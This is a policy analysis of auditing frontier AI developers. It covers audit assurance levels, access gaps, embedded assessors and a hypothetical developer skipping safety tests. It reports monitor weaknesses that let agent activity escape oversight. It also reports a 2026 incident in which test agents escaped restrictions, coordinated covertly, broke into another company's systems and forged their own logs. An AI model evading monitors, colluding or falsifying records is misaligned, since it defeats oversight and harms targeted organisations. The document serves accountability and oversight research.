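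A developer that knows the date of an audit has time to tidy its documents and prepare its staff. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and restaurant kitchens make some of their visits without warning. Charnock and colleagues think unannounced visits would be harder at an AI company, where visitors may need background checks, company laptops and supervision. A regulator could arrange most of these in advance and keep only the date secret.

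Staff are an uncertain source of information. They may censor themselves in front of an auditor or move a discussion to a channel the auditor cannot read. But they may tell an auditor about concerns they have never raised with management, and an auditor who works in the building has more chances to hear them.

Calder could refuse to give an auditor something, possibly for a legitimate reason. A company may fear that whatever it hands over will end up in a lawsuit, because an American court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

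### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence readers can place in the result. The table's last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Time | Access | What could still escape the auditor | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface; some documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
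| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sustained concealment; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full; authority to examine any part of the company | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring systems | Possibly early 2027 |
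| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that a level 2 audit would cost around $1 million or more, again with high uncertainty.

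Calder's obligation calls for a level 2 audit. Auditors at that level rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, and they can detect carelessness or selective reporting of favourable test results. However, they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so q, the chance of detecting a real shortfall, depends on what Calder does after skipping the tests. The auditor will probably notice that fifteen tests are missing if Calder leaves accurate logs, but may well miss the shortfall if Calder forges them.

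A larger fine gives Calder more reason to forge records, so q may fall as F rises. One remedy is a separate, heavier penalty for falsifying records, which could apply to individual managers as well as the company.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can be right about one system but misleading about the company. Calder may have tested its public model properly while its engineers use a more dangerous one internally. It may also change the model's filters or tools after the auditors leave, so a conclusion about the product's safety can go out of date within days or weeks. Such changes are a less serious problem for an audit of past effort, because they don't affect whether Calder ran forty tests in May, though they may make those tests less useful.

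### Claims that auditors cannot check

Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI rules already demand more than outside auditors can verify. They compared 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, international declarations and one vetoed bill, on a five-step scale of access. At the lowest step, an outsider sees only the model's outputs. The next steps add company documents, then partial access to the model's internal workings, then full access to the model, its training data and the training process. At the highest step, a state inspects the developer under its own legal powers.

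For each instrument, one paper estimated A, the level of access needed to produce the evidence it relies on, and V, the highest level that outside evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. The audit gap is how far A exceeds V. The paper coloured an instrument green if V was at least as high as A, amber if a controlled access arrangement could close the gap, and red if closing it would take a kind of access that evaluators do not yet have at scale.

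Their full table has three red entries, sixteen amber, one part green and part amber, and one without a rating. The red entries are the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The partly green entry is Singapore's testing scheme, which mostly covers properties outsiders can measure, such as bias.

These counts are only a rough guide. The accompanying text refers to four red entries, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the instruments against the original legal text. They give SB 53 and the European rules for general-purpose models the same access code but different colours, so the colours seem to reflect their view of the underlying safety claims as well as the access needed. They also describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties, although it allows fines of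 up to $1 million per violation.

Their central argument, which does not depend on the counts, is that no amount of testing from outside can establish that a model lacks some hidden property. They propose adding evidence from inside the model, such as a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms in only 1% of cases. These would be very good values of q and f for an audit. But the researchers measured single responses in prepared scenarios, and they had access that independent verifiers do not have under current rules.

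An obligation can avoid much of this problem by requiring work instead of results. To check whether Calder ran forty tests, an auditor needs logs, computing records and perhaps some interviews, most of which belong on the second step of the scale. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their position if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence about a company's process as sufficient proof of the stronger safety claims. Calder's auditor needs such evidence only to establish whether Calder did the work.

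Auditing the work is difficult too. Confirming that Calder trained no other model in secret also means showing that something is absent, which takes complete computing records. Brundage and colleagues expect such records only at level 3. Repairs are also harder to check than test counts, partly because a model that passes a repeated test may only have learned to hide the dangerous ability. A regulator that wants an enforceable rule should therefore make as much of the duty countable as it sensibly can.

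### Who looks inside, and who can stop the work

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) addresses the question closest to Calder's case. It proposes that an outside party review whether a company follows its own safety framework. It distinguishes this from reviewing whether the framework is good enough and from auditing legal duties. The last distinction has since become less sharp in California, where a company that breaks its own framework can now be violating the law.

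Charnock and colleagues propose a broader approach, embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators would work in the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar work. The closest models are the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants and the examiners stationed permanently at the largest banks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, would also give the people on site the authority to stop things. The table compares the two proposals.

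| | Charnock and colleagues | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | Employee-level access for an independent team |
| Payment | No significant commercial ties, and no payment that depends on the findings | A shared fund to which all participating developers contribute |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every three months, with narrow redactions | Who holds each power, a summary of each major decision, and how long building and checking took |
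| Power to stop work | None; serious concerns go to the board, and later perhaps to government | Authority to halt a short, published list of actions |

The list of actions might include starting a training run above a certain size or releasing a model above a certain level of ability. The person with authority to stop these actions would not report to the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator who can only publish is an auditor, "and an audit arrives after the training run". They do not expect the whole scheme at once, so for now they ask developers only to publish who can stop which actions, and leave the contract and the law for later.

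A power to stop a release works as a check before the fact, and whoever holds it will face the same temptation as the regulator who waived Calder's release ban. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want each developer to name a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation, or to admit that there has been none. That would give outsiders at least some evidence of whether the power is real.

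Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may grow too fond of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest moving evaluators between companies, or having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. They also mention the US rule that makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they have examined. Each measure has a drawback in a field with so few qualified people, because a new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

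### The first assessments

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, at Anthropic. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another flaw had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of learning of it.

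This is good evidence that access to a company's live systems raises q, but q is still hard to estimate because nobody knows what METR missed. In Gujarat, the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with a second measurement. A developer's senior managers could do something similar by planting a few faults without telling their staff or the auditors, then counting how many the auditors found. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but even a rough estimate of q would be an improvement.

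METR was also testing whether a safeguard worked, not whether Anthropic had kept all its promises. Brundage and colleagues list two earlier examples that may come closest to a completed review of a developer's own safety work. In one, which they count among the first level 1 audits, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In the other, outside reviewers examined the safety work behind OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models. Both covered a company's assessment of particular risks rather than every commitment in its framework. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should provide more direct evidence.

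### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate. Their investigation is the clearest case so far of outsiders checking afterwards what happened inside a leading developer.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that two METR staff and one Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they did so without payment. The original plan was for two days, but Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and deal with limitations in earlier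 versions of their report. One of the investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the work began a week before OpenAI gave a talk on the incident at Black Hat, a security conference.

The investigators' access was seriously limited. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also defined the period under investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives this period as July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) gives June 26 to July 13.

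OpenAI had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the report except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators therefore stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Such a statement is a simple protection against capture. If the investigators are honest, readers will know whether a company removed anything important, though not what it removed.

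The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated through an unapproved message board. According to noze, about 700 of them took part in the attack. One of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test would score them. The investigators did not set out to determine whether OpenAI had met its safety commitments, so their report cannot confirm or rule out a shortfall. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some matters.

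Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a United Nations scientific panel, report that the agents had falsified their own activity logs, and noze adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. The software under test had forged these records, apparently without any human wanting it to, whereas auditors usually worry about forgery by the company. Developers already use AI models to test and monitor other models, so an AI agent might well run Calder's forty tests and write the logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the system watching an agent should write the record, never the agent. An auditor should ask who or what wrote each log before relying on it.

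OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed model development" because of the incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had not noticed these break-ins at the time, so a regulator that opened an investigation only after a visible accident would have missed them too. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

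These were the companies' own decisions, and the published accounts describe no penalty for an adverse finding. Stein and colleagues recommend that developers commit before an audit to how they will respond to particular results. Such a commitment would have made OpenAI's response easier to judge.

METR has since asked for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's terms. The commenter suggested that the law should require companies to accept independent investigations of incidents above a certain severity, and to give investigators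 the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have.

### Would such audits deter a reluctant developer?

Both embedded assessments took place because the developer agreed to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to arrange occasional reviews when they expect good results. The audit probability a is therefore probably very low at present for a developer that has skipped its safety work and has had no public accident. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised evaluators ongoing access, with desks, laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. If Anthropic keeps that promise, an audit there will be close to certain. But the company could withdraw the promise, as it withdrew its commitment to pause, whereas a contract or a statute would be harder to abandon.

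The outlook for q is better, at least for a developer that cooperates. A single evaluator found real weaknesses at Anthropic in three weeks, and three people learned a good deal about a very large incident at OpenAI in six days. But both companies had reason to help, and there is no comparable evidence about a developer that wants to hide something. Such a developer would presumably offer less access than OpenAI did.

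The evidence on κ, the chance that an auditor suppresses a finding, is mixed. The investigators at OpenAI took no payment, according to noze, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. METR did not need approval from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to publish an earlier report on them. But METR and the few organisations like it depend on developers to let them in again. OpenAI also faced no fine over the findings, and κ could be higher under a binding obligation, where developers have more to lose.

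Charnock and colleagues would let the developer point out factual errors before a report is published. This should reduce f, the chance of a false finding, but it also lets the developer argue about wording. They would limit the time for corrections and leave the final text to the evaluators. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Such a clause might attract hesitant developers to a voluntary scheme, but in a compulsory one it would give Calder a legal way to suppress the report.

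Whether audit findings arrive in time depends on their purpose. Engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic in May, but the company understood its wider significance only after an internal audit in July. The outside report appeared on August 26, 44 days after the end of the period it covered, which is quick for an investigation but more than three months after the first signs. A level 2 audit alone takes months. If one began at Calder three months after the model's release, the result might come half a year or more after the release, when Calder could already be selling its next model.

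A late finding can still support a fine if the records survive and the government is willing to impose one, but it cannot prevent Calder from repeating the same shortcut on the next model. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each developer publish how long every new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would also state in advance which reviews it must complete before its next major step. They accept that neither figure measures safety and that companies will try to manipulate both. But if checking fell steadily further behind building, everyone would see that the audits were examining models the developer had already replaced.

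Continuous access could shorten the delay considerably, since evaluators would already have permission to enter and know the company's systems. Anthropic's repair within a day shows how quickly a company can act on a finding when the evaluator works inside the company and the company wants to fix the fault. If a developer does not want to fix a fault, the evaluator would still need someone outside the company who can act on the finding.
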